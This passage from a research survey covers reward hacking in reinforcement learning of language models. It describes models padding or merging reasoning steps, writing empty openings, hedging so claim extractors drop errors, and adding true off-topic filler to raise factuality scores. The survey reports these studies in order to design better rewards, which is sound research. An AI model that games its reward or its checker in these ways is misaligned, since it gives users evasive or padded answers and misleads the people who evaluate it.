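The cause was the average that the algorithm subtracted from each step's reward. Suppose two solutions each earn a total of 0.5, one in a single step and the other in five, and other solutions average 0.1 per step. After the subtraction, the one-step solution's total is 0.4 and the five-step solution's is zero. In the four-rule example the effect was reversed, because subtracting a negative average gave every extra sentence a bonus. The fix was to calculate the average over tokens instead of steps, using the maximum response length, so that splitting or merging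 steps no longer changed the amount subtracted.

In the other failure, the model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues consider this failure inevitable with this type of scorer unless training also uses some correct answers. The failure is also consistent with the minimum rule's bias against longer answers.

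Final-answer rewards did not prevent collapse in every run. In one run with doubled step rewards, training collapsed within five updates after long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear. The researchers tried withholding the reward from solutions that a program flagged for repeating identical stretches of text. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program did not detect.

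### Splitting and merging steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared several ways of using step judgments in GRPO. Their judge was a language model that explained its verdict on each step before deciding whether the whole solution was correct. Their "step-augmented" reward gave one score to the whole solution:

0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y

Here k is the number of steps marked correct, n is the total number of steps, and y is 1 if the judge accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, a difficult school competition. The starting model scored about 30%.

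| Reward | Accuracy | Reward hacking observed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer checked against the correct one | 38% | None reported |
| Judge's overall verdict | 41.1% | Appending solved problems, if the format was unrestricted |
| Step-augmented | Lowest of the four judge-based rewards | Splitting steps |
| Step scores divided by step count, plus verdict | 41.2% | Merging everything into one step |
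| Verdict applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0% | Adding more and more steps |

The last two failures occurred in versions without a penalty on the number of steps.

The step-augmented reward led to the dilution expected from averaging, since splitting correct steps into smaller ones raises the share of steps marked correct. In the paper's example, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions were right. The longer one began, "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used", and then spread a simple conversion over several lines. Splitting steps can't raise the share in a flawless solution, where it is already 100%, so the model was probably applying a habit that had increased its reward on problems where it made mistakes.

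Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect. In a fully correct solution, each of n steps earns 1/n, so the total is 1 however many steps there are. But the algorithm subtracts the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, a one-step solution totals 0.9 after the subtraction and a ten-step solution totals 0. This is the same bias against multiple steps that Cheng and colleagues found, and it led to the same behaviour.

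The most accurate reward used the judge's verdict on the solution to set the direction of the update, but updated only steps whose marks agreed with that verdict. For example, it left correct steps in a failed solution alone. Without a penalty on step count, the solutions kept growing, and the judge marked few steps as wrong in very long ones. Extra length can therefore also help by making the judge less likely to notice errors, an effect the four-rule example left out.

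These results don't suggest that local credit is the main cause of these failures. The step-augmented reward judged steps separately but gave the whole solution one score, and the model still padded. The overall verdict was also open to reward hacking. When the format was unrestricted, the model would fail a problem, then add a different one it could solve, and the judge would award full marks. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Both versions tested in PURE used local credit, and changing the way rewards were combined was enough to prevent the early collapse.

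Other studies describe the same incentives. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) warns that an earlier method, which identifies steps by labels such as "Step 1", lets a model gain reward by splitting a large step into many small ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites reports of models adding many correct but unnecessary steps, or using extremely few, without becoming more accurate. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the average step reward instead of the total to limit reward hacking, but the step-augmented result shows that averaging also has a weakness.

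Rewarding reasoning steps doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model trained with a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, correct or not. On 1,319 school-level problems, it wrote an average of 6.1 lines. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of their lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). Empty padding would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The bonus also stopped at three lines, so writing more did not increase it.

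### A penalty that did not shorten the answers

Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward that is a useful test of the prediction that penalties alone lead to shorter text. Their scorer estimates h, the chance that the reasoning goes wrong at a given step if it was sound until then. The reward for the step is log(1 − h), which is never positive. If h is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 over three steps, the rewards are about −0.01, −0.02 and −0.22. They add up to the logarithm of 0.78, the estimated chance that all three steps are sound.

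The model's answers didn't collapse under this reward, probably because the researchers trained the scorer so that its combined estimate for a full solution predicts whether the final answer is correct. Stopping early should then lower the score. This resembles the ideal from reward shaping, in which each step is rewarded only for what it adds to the expected final result. The model averaged 48.5% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE without final-answer rewards and 36.9% for an ordinary process reward model.

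When the researchers instead used the logarithm of an ordinary process reward model's score, responses became much shorter, as expected from the arithmetic. But responses also became shorter when the researchers kept their own scorer and used 1 − h as the reward. That reward is never negative, so adding it up should have encouraged more steps, and the combination rule alone doesn't explain why responses shortened.

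### From steps to sentences

Safe reasoning steps, such as a plan that never reaches a calculation or a statement that the problem needs to be understood, are much like filler. Models could also split and merge sentences in prose, as they do with reasoning steps. If a reward counts sentences, a model could spread one safe point over several sentences, or pack several claims into one long sentence so that only one fault counts.

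The experiment closest to ordinary prose is in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Models answered questions about a supplied passage, and when the final answer was correct, each sentence of reasoning scored +1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. The models could still collect reward by writing supported sentences that added no information, so the researchers also penalized redundant sentences. Trained with this reward, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved its average answer accuracy from 44.9% to 62.3%, and the share of answers that the passage supported rose from 66.2% to 79.8%.

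Repetition has also appeared in written criticism. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers and explain their faults. When the reward measured how many of a human reviewer's points the model covered, the model wrote too many criticisms. When the reward also took precision into account, the model later began to repeat identical criticisms. The coverage measure had been the most accurate way to identify sound criticism in an earlier check on 49 hand-labelled examples, at 94%, so a measure that works well on existing text can still be easy to exploit once a model trains on it.

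The effects could be weaker or stronger in prose. PURE and the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all used a KL weight of 0.001, which does little to hold a model near its starting point. A heavier weight might produce milder changes, although Gao and colleagues used 0.1 and still saw severe padding. The effects could be stronger because few open-ended questions have a single correct answer to check against. In mathematics, developers can often check answers automatically, and doing so for even a tenth of the problems helped to stabilize PURE.

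Mathematics has no close counterpart to a hedge. Writing that a length is "possibly 30" doesn't make a wrong calculation right, and a program that extracts the final answer will ignore "possibly", whereas a judge checking facts might treat a hedged error more leniently. The closest equivalent in these experiments is a vague plan in place of a calculation, which omits the result instead of softening it.

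## Hedged claims and repeated caveats

Whether a hedge protects a model from a penalty depends on how the checker handles it. Most automatic fact-checkers for long answers work in two stages. An *extractor* splits the text into short claims, and a *verifier* compares each claim with evidence. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge kept its record until 1964. If a model writes "It kept the record until 1981", the verifier should reject the claim. If the model writes "It may have kept the record until 1981", the result depends on whether the extractor keeps the words "may have".

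| Claim that reaches the verifier | Likely verdict | Does the hedge help? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Gate Bridge kept the record until 1981" | Rejected | No |
| "The Golden Gate Bridge may have kept the record until 1981" | Depends on the verifier | Sometimes |
| None, because the extractor treats the sentence as speculation | No verdict | Yes |

The second case is unclear because "may" changes what counts as a mistake. Evidence that the year was 1964 refutes the claim that it was 1981, but it less clearly refutes the claim that it may have been 1981.

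### How three fact-checkers treat hedges

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies into short facts and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports. Their method extracts facts from each sentence without looking at the surrounding sentences, and excludes answers in which the model refuses to respond. They chose biographies because their facts are mostly specific and objective, and they assume that whether Wikipedia supports a given fact is beyond dispute. A claim hedged with "may have" doesn't fit that assumption well, and the scoring formula has no separate category for tentative claims.

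Caveats can lose points under FActScore. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search-based chatbot, one of which was that a person's life was "not well-documented". Wikipedia rarely comments on how well a person's life is documented, so FActScore may count an honest caveat of this kind as unsupported.

SAFE, a later system, checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia alone. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction instructions almost unchanged. They criticize both systems for extracting everything, including opinions and hypotheticals, so a hedged sentence will usually reach the verifier in some form. SAFE then rewrites claims to clear up vague references and removes those it classifies as irrelevant. When Song and colleagues ran it on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, but 58% of those removed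 were relevant.

Song and colleagues' own system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. They instruct the extractor to skip hypotheticals, opinions and advice, and they include worked examples. In one, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett and adds that NBA history "might have been different" if he had played elsewhere. The correct output contains only the quotation. The bridge sentence's "may have kept the record until 1981" is a guess about what actually happened rather than a hypothetical, so the extractor could plausibly keep or drop that sentence.

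Leaving out speculation makes sense when measuring accuracy. Human annotators preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, and *Only Say What You Know* still used VeriScore as its main measure in 2026. But training a model on such a score gives it an incentive to hedge, because it can learn which wording makes the extractor drop a claim.

If the extractor keeps a vague claim, though, the vagueness can lower the score. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Of 320 claims that people checked by hand, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. Some of the unsettled claims were too general to check, such as "Martha had passed away."

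A weaker verb can also make a claim easier to support. One claim in the study was that parents "can" choose traits such as eye colour, and the evidence was that they "could" do so in theory. Two annotators accepted the claim, but the third did not, because of the difference between the two words. Using "could" in the claim would have removed that objection.

### What it costs to have a claim dropped

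VeriScore combines precision with recall, which limits how much a model can gain by dropping claims. If an answer has C claims and S of them are supported, precision P is S/C. Recall R is S/K, capped at 1, where K is a typical number of claims for that kind of question. The final score is 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose K is 10, and the answer has nine claims besides the one about the bridge's record. Evidence supports eight of them.

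| The sentence about the record | Precision alone | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and correct | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Firm and wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hedged, and dropped by the extractor | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Under precision alone, the firm version has the higher expected score only if the model is more than 89% likely to be right. Under VeriScore, the threshold is 42%. A model that is 70% sure of the year would therefore gain from the hedge under precision and lose from it under VeriScore.

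This protection disappears once an answer has enough supported claims to reach the maximum recall. If K is 5 in the same example, the threshold returns to about 89%. A reward that includes recall can therefore still encourage hedging in long answers if it measures recall by counting supported claims without checking whether the answer contains the needed ones.

### Other ways to escape the extractor

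*CREDENCE* (2026) instructs its extractor to preserve modality, including the difference between "kept" and "may have kept". But the automatic check for this looks for reporting verbs such as "claimed" and "suggested", so it would probably miss a dropped "may".

*Think Through Uncertainty* penalizes unverifiable claims instead of ignoring them. Its instructions rule out pure hypotheticals and unconditional speculation about the future. They also require claims to be specific and unambiguous, which should discourage vagueness. The instructions don't directly address guesses about past events, so "may have kept the record until 1981" might still pass as verifiable.

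Attributing a claim to somebody else can work like a hedge. *TriQua* (2026), a method for splitting answers into facts, treats a reported opinion as a claim that the opinion exists. Under that rule, "Some historians think the bridge kept the record until 1981" needs evidence only that some historians think this, even if they are wrong about the bridge.

Ambiguity can have the same effect. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a claim extractor for fact-checking. Claimify first removes unverifiable content, then looks for sentences with several possible meanings. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, it excludes the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear and checkable. This is sensible in fact-checking, where checking the wrong interpretation would be misleading. But if the rule were part of a training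 reward, a model could learn that unclear sentences avoid penalties.

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in medical training, where the verifier favoured vague diagnoses that matched many diseases. To counter this, the researchers compared each diagnosis with a list of related but wrong diagnoses from the original case, and penalised it as too vague if it matched most of them. The same test would also penalise "The bridge lost its record in the twentieth century", which fits 1981 as well as 1964.

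Training can also reward hedging without claim-level judging. *CoRe* (2026) trained a model to rewrite queries for a video search engine, and the model learned to add clauses that covered several things the user might have meant. This raised the reward because the relevance scorer gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with the videos. The scorer also ignored anything beyond a length limit, so the extra text did not lower the score. *CoRe* then added penalties for long queries and for queries that ran past the limit.

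### Hedging in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) is one of the few papers to directly measure hedging after training with claim-level feedback. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write detailed image captions, typically 150 to 300 words long. The model first learned from captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for two million images, then did reinforcement learning with GRPO on 10,000 images, writing eight captions for each.

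The judge, also Gemini 3 Pro, compares each caption with a reference caption that Gemini wrote for the same image. It lists concrete differences, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks both versions against the image. The reference can be wrong too, so the judge records errors on either side. Each error has a severity:

- **Severity 3:** a false claim, such as a wrong count or an object that isn't there, with a default weight of 1.6.
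- **Severity 2:** a missing or incomplete detail, with a weight of 1.25.
- **Severity 1:** a minor error of style or interpretation, with a weight of 1.

The main reward compares the two captions:

R = ½ − ½ × (E_A − E_B)/(1.6 × D)

E_A is the total weight of the errors in the model's caption, E_B is the total for the reference, and D is the number of differences. The fraction (E_A − E_B)/(1.6 × D) is always between −1 and 1. Suppose the judge finds five differences. The model's caption has one false claim and one omission, for a total of 2.85, and the reference has one minor error, for a total of 1. The fraction is 1.85/8, or 0.23, and the reward is about 0.38. A caption with fewer or less serious errors than the reference scores above 0.5.

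A second version, the actor-only reward, leaves out the reference's errors and gives a reward of 1 − E_A/(1.6 × D), or 0.64 in this example. If the judge finds no differences, both versions give a neutral reward, so a caption can't get the full reward by being too vague to contradict the reference. In both versions, the judge evaluates specific differences, but the whole caption receives one score.

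The researchers dealt with hedging in two ways. They instructed the judge to treat phrases such as "possibly A" or "A or B" as errors when the image clearly shows which is right, but to accept them when the image is unclear. They also multiplied the finished reward by a penalty:

exp(−c × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here, n_amb is the number of hedging phrases in the caption, and n_free is an allowance of one phrase per 90 words. The constant c is 0.1, so each phrase beyond the allowance lowers the reward by about 10%. A 270-word caption is allowed three hedging phrases. If it contains eight, the five extra phrases multiply the reward by 0.61, which lowers a reward of 0.38 to 0.23.

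To test the penalty, the researchers compared versions trained with and without it.

| Measure | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases per 100 words | 0.89 | 1.75 |
| Hallucinations per caption | 1.52 | 1.60 |
| Missing facts per caption | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Errors per caption, minus the reference's errors | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Without the penalty, the model hedged about twice as often, or roughly four times in a 250-word caption instead of two. The judge's instructions already counted unnecessary hedges as errors, but the instructions alone did not keep hedging as low as adding the penalty did.

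It's less clear that the claim-level reward caused the extra hedging. The paper doesn't give the model's hedging rate before reinforcement learning. If the model already used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words, the reward caused no increase and the penalty reduced hedging that was already there. If it used 0.89, the reward may have doubled the rate. The paper also gives no hedging rate for the actor-only reward or the whole-answer rewards, so these results don't show whether claim-level judging leads to more hedging than a single judgement of the whole caption.

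The comparison also doesn't show how many of the hedges were strategic. The penalty detects hedges by matching a fixed list of patterns, including "probably", "around" and "hard to tell", so it can't distinguish an evasive "around 30 people" from a reasonable estimate of a crowd. If many of the extra hedges had been hiding false claims, removing them should have exposed more hallucinations, but there were slightly fewer with the penalty. This is consistent with the model being able to state many of the hedged claims firmly, though it may also have corrected or left out the doubtful ones.

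The differences in accuracy are too small to settle this. The hallucination and omission figures come from 160 images, so the two versions differ by only about 13 hallucinations and 6 missing facts. Three human experts audited about 300 of the judge's labels and agreed with 87%. The benchmark counts a claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, and some hedged errors may escape that test as well. The model trained without the penalty did slightly better on the last measure in the table, as one would expect if hedges hid some errors from the judge, but it also had the higher hallucination count.

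### Heavier penalties for false claims

The researchers also varied the severity weights, without the hedging penalty. The last column of the table below is calculated from the weights, assuming that the reference mentions a detail and the model isn't sure of it. A wrong statement is a severity-3 error and an omission is a severity-2 error, so with weights w₃ and w₂, stating the detail has a lower expected penalty than omitting it if its chance of being right is above 1 − w₂/w₃.

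| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption | Chance of being right needed to state a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 25% |

With equal weights, a wrong guess is penalized no more than an omission, so training encourages guessing. Raising the weight on false claims from 1 to 2 removed 0.86 hallucinations per caption and added 0.43 missing facts, or one new omission for every two hallucinations avoided. The larger change came between the first two settings, where the calculated threshold also moves most. The paper doesn't report hedging at each setting, so the extra caution is visible only as omissions.

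These thresholds are lower than those for rewards that measure only precision, because the judge counts missing details as errors. If the judge follows its instructions, it also counts a hedge like "red or brown" as an error when the object is clearly red. Claim-level judging can avoid rewarding evasion, largely by including omissions and unnecessary hedges in the list of faults.

### Claim-level and whole-answer rewards compared

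The same study trained two models with whole-answer rewards, for which Gemini gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. Gemini was given the image and a reference caption when scoring one model, and only the image when scoring the other. In both cases, the researchers asked it to consider accuracy and coverage, to penalize hallucination more than omission, and to penalize strategic hedging. They used the same starting model, images and training settings as for the claim-level rewards.

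The whole-answer rewards quickly reduced hallucinations, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference. The comparative claim-level reward kept captions longest and omissions low. The actor-only reward made captions more cautious but did not shorten them sharply. On a separate captioning benchmark, the models differed most in how well they described the number of objects.

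| Training | Average score, all categories | Score for number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Claim-level, compared with reference | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Claim-level, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Whole-answer, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Whole-answer, without reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |

A model can easily get a count wrong, and a judge can easily notice, so leaving numbers out is the cautious choice. The models trained with whole-answer rewards got worse at describing numbers, while both models trained with claim-level rewards improved.

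This is good evidence against the idea that checking individual claims always makes a model more evasive than judging the complete text. But the comparison changes more than the size of the unit that the judge reads. The claim-level judge had to list specific omissions, and fixed weights set how much each one lowered the score. The whole-answer judge could weigh accuracy against coverage freely, though it was told to treat hallucination as worse. The paper also describes the phrase-counting penalty only for the claim-level rewards. And because every version gave each caption one score, the results don't show the effects of local credit.

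### When one caveat at the top isn't enough

A careful writer who is unsure of several dates might open with "These dates are from memory and may be off by a few years", then state them plainly. A judge that reads each sentence alone would not apply that caveat to the later sentences, so a model could avoid more penalties by writing "possibly", "around" or "may have" in every sentence with a date. The prose would then be repetitive, even if the uncertainty is real.

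In the four-rule example, hedging a claim raised its chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.95 and added 0.30 to the sum. If an answer has four such claims and the judge reads each sentence in isolation, hedging all four adds 1.20, while an opening caveat leaves their scores unchanged. If the judge reads the full answer and applies the caveat to all four claims, one caveat could add the same 1.20, and there would be no reason to repeat it.

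Fact-checkers differ in how much of the answer they use. FActScore splits each sentence without any context. The original VeriScore extractor receives the question, up to three sentences before the current one, and one sentence after it. From the fifth sentence on, its input would no longer include a caveat made in the first. SAFE uses the whole response when it rewrites claims, and a cheaper, fine-tuned version of VeriScore also receives the whole response.

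More context may not help, because these systems mainly use context to identify what a sentence refers to. An extractor may replace "it" with "the Golden Gate Bridge" and still leave out the warning that the dates are uncertain. In VeriScore, the verifier receives only the extracted claim and the search results, so a warning omitted from the claim can't affect the verdict.

The extractor can also spread a hedge over several claims or drop it. *Molecular Facts* (2024), a study of how much context extracted claims should carry, notes that the same biographies yield an average of 20 to 33 claims, depending on the extraction method. In one of its examples, a statement that an athlete won a medal at the European Championships in 1986 could stay as one claim or become separate claims about the medal, the event and the date. If the original sentence says that the athlete "may have" won it, splitting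 the sentence requires a choice about which of the three claims should keep the hedge.

Training can favour repeated caveats even when the judge applies the opening caveat correctly. If each reward affects only the tokens of its own sentence, as in CorVer, the opening caveat gets no credit for preventing penalties on later sentences. A "possibly" inside one of those sentences does get credit. Under the more common approach, each token receives the sum of all later rewards, so the opening caveat would get credit too.

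Repeating a caveat increases the reward only under some scoring systems. If the extractor drops "These dates may be wrong" as unverifiable, repeating the sentence adds nothing to the reward. Training is then more likely to produce hedges inside the factual sentences than repeated caveats.

### Existing studies and a possible test

The closest research deals with related problems. Metropolitansky and Larson proposed a test for whether an extracted claim has lost important context. They search for evidence on the claim and on a version with as much context as possible, then check whether the verdict changes. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" might look false if Smith opposes regulation in most areas, but true once the claim specifies a podcast about electric vehicles. The same procedure could show how often an opening caveat changes a verdict, although they used it to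 compare extractors, not to study training.

*LoGU* (2024) trained models to express uncertainty about specific details in long answers. To create the training data, it broke answers into individual claims. It then used ordinary fine-tuning, followed by training on preferred and rejected answers. On three sets of factual questions, answers became more accurate and the models expressed uncertainty in more appropriate places. The method treats uncertainty as either present or absent. The study didn't measure recall because its question sets had no complete reference answers.

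In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model when its answer helped a reader make well-calibrated predictions about related questions, meaning that about 30% of the events the reader gave a 30% chance should turn out to be true. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way was much better calibrated than models trained for factuality, with similar accuracy. An opening caveat could earn reward if it changed the reader's predictions, so the method doesn't require a hedge in every sentence.

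None of these studies isolates the effect of the judge's context on repeated hedging. An experiment could do so by training copies of one model on the same questions, with the same judge and combination rule, and changing only two things:

- **What the judge reads:** one sentence alone, or that sentence with the full answer.
- **Where the reward goes:** to the tokens of that sentence, or to the whole answer.

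If the hypothesis is right, only the version with a full-context judge and a whole-answer reward should give a single opening caveat the same value as separate hedges. The researchers would also need to measure the starting model, a measurement missing from *ClaimDiff-RL*. They could count hedges by position and record how often a caveat rewords an earlier one.

The position of a hedge alone doesn't show that it is strategic. Min and colleagues found that later parts of biographies contained more errors in all three systems they studied, so an honest model might hedge more towards the end. The experiment would have to compare claims of similar difficulty, or sample several answers to each question and check whether the model hedges facts it gives consistently.

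Researchers could run a smaller test without training a model. They could write two versions of each answer, one with a caveat at the top and one with a hedge in every uncertain sentence, and score both with existing checkers. If the second version consistently scored higher, there would be an incentive to repeat hedges, but only training could show whether models respond to it.

### Knowledge or wording

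A penalty can change how a model expresses a belief without correcting the belief. Suppose a model writes "It may have kept the record until 1981", and the year is wrong. If that sentence scores better than expected, training reinforces the wrong year along with the hedge.

To find out whether a factuality penalty has changed more than wording, researchers could ask the model short questions before and after training and score the answers, ignoring hedges. They could also check whether its hedges still match its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines that match, grouping variants such as "possible" and "possibly" but keeping "probably" separate because it expresses more confidence. A simple count of hedges, like the one in *ClaimDiff-RL*, would miss a shift from "probably" to "possibly".

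The captioning experiment suggests that claim-level training can affect more than wording. Training on Gemini's captions had lowered the model's average score on five sets of questions about images from 66.9 to 58.2. Reinforcement learning with the comparative claim-level reward raised it to 63.5, compared with 61.3 and 60.1 for the two whole-answer rewards. When the researchers applied the actor-only reward to the original Qwen model, its score rose only from 66.9 to 67.5. Most of the larger gain may therefore have come from recovering abilities that the caption training had weakened.

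## Safe filler, refusals and one-word answers under factuality rewards

A model that answers questions in prose can avoid a factual penalty by softening a claim, surrounding it with low-risk true statements, or declining to answer. Experiments with factuality rewards have produced both filler and refusals, and in some of them the model's starting point or learning rate mattered as much as the reward.

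### Where the factual errors are

The 2023 question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues compared local credit with a whole-answer reward. The model, T5-large, is small by today's standards. It answered ambiguous factual questions from passages the researchers supplied, and the human-written answers in the data averaged about 65 words. The researchers first trained the model on 1,000 of those answers. Annotators then marked errors in the model's own answers, and the researchers used the marks to train the three reward models, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The annotators also compared whole answers with each other, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a single preference reward for another copy of the model.

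| Training | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| One preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

Relevance errors include repetition and incoherence. The scores come from the same reward models that trained the last version, which gives that version an advantage. But people who checked answers to 200 questions also found that it did better than the preference-trained version on all three kinds of error. For overall quality, they preferred it on 30.5% of questions and the preference-trained version on 24.5%, with ties on the rest.

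Irrelevant and repetitive clauses became more common after training with the single preference reward, but stayed at the same level with the three separate rewards. One of those three rewards was meant to discourage such clauses, so the researchers also trained versions with one reward removed. These results come from a different set of questions.

| Rewards used | Average length | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
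|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 97 | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 |
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| No relevance reward | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| No factuality reward | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| No completeness reward | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied heavily from the passages, and about three-quarters of its clauses had relevance errors. A smaller share of its sentences were accurate than with all three rewards. But the factuality reward added up sentence scores, so the total could still rise. If sentences were about equally long in both versions, the longer answers earned roughly 47% more factuality reward.

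Without the factuality reward, answers were shorter and more relevant but much less accurate. The model tended to answer the question directly and ignore the passages. Wu and colleagues found that more than 80% of the factual errors annotators marked were in direct answers, not in background information. The direct answer, which the reader needs most, is therefore also the most likely to lose a point, and a model can raise its score by writing more background.

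The relevance reward was enough to counter this pressure. With the factuality and relevance rewards but no completeness reward, answers were slightly shorter than before training and contained fewer relevance errors. Sentence-level factuality rewards can therefore make a model more accurate without adding filler, as long as training also penalizes irrelevant text.

### True claims about the wrong subject

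FactGRPO, the whole-answer reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adds two terms to S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the answer and S the number with support:

S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The main version of the method sets λ to 0 and μ to 0.1, so it has no separate detail bonus.

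Suppose an answer contains ten claims and eight have support. The first term is 8/11, or 0.73. Adding five true claims about something else raises it to 13/16, or 0.81. Deleting the two false claims raises it to 8/9, or 0.89, and correcting them raises it to 10/11, or 0.91. Adding unrelated claims raises the term least, but it's the only one of the three changes that doesn't require identifying the false claims.

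The paper added the other two terms because models were expected to exploit precision. An answer containing a single correct fact has perfect precision, so one term rewards detail. A model could still earn both rewards by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article for every question, so the other term compares overall quality. In an early run, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

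The table gives results for different versions of the reward, tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters) and averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
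| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had inflated its precision and detail scores with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. That would explain why a bonus for detail raised precision, since general statements are easier to get right.

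This is good evidence that training on checked claims can increase filler, though the win rate isn't a direct count of filler because it reflects GPT-4o's overall assessment of an answer. Reinforcement learning on precision alone raised the number of supported claims per answer from 17.5, the level after supervised training, to 30. That result doesn't support the expectation that rewarding only precision would make answers shorter.

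The relevance term restored the win rate, but it is small compared with the reward available from padding. In the ten-claim example, seven off-topic claims would add slightly more reward than the 0.1 that the answer would give up if they made it lose the comparison. An answer that was going to lose the comparison anyway can add filler without losing any reward.

### How much filler was there before training?

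Amatya and colleagues compared FactGRPO with four other methods under the same conditions. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained models to prefer whichever of two answers had the larger share of correct facts. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labelled both complete answers and single sentences as good or bad. The other two methods were designed for questions with short answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewarded correct answers, refusals and well-supported reasoning, while *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

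Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested the results on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. None of the published results reproduced in full. On the common tests, no method clearly improved on the original model, except for a small gain by FactGRPO on biographies. FAITH also appeared to improve, but that gain came from its one-word answers.

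The researchers used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request, and counted supported but irrelevant claims as filler. For each of the four methods that still produced long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler. FactGRPO had the fewest, at 178 (36%), even though its reward rose with the number of filler claims.

In one extreme example, a FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It wrote that it might not have any information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A plain refusal would have scored 0 because it contains no claims. In another example, an answer about the Shaolin Temple instead of the humorist Shaolin scored 0.84.

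Those answers came from a run without the relevance term. They show that filler increases the reward, but not that training made filler more common. The table gives the average number of filler claims per answer, which is the number of supported claims minus the number of those that passed the relevance check.

| Model | Claims per biography | Filler claims | Claims per general answer | Filler claims |
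|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 1.4 | 29.4 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.9 | 26.6 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 1.3 | 28.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 1.3 | 33.1 | 3.9 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 1.1 | 25.4 | 4.4 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

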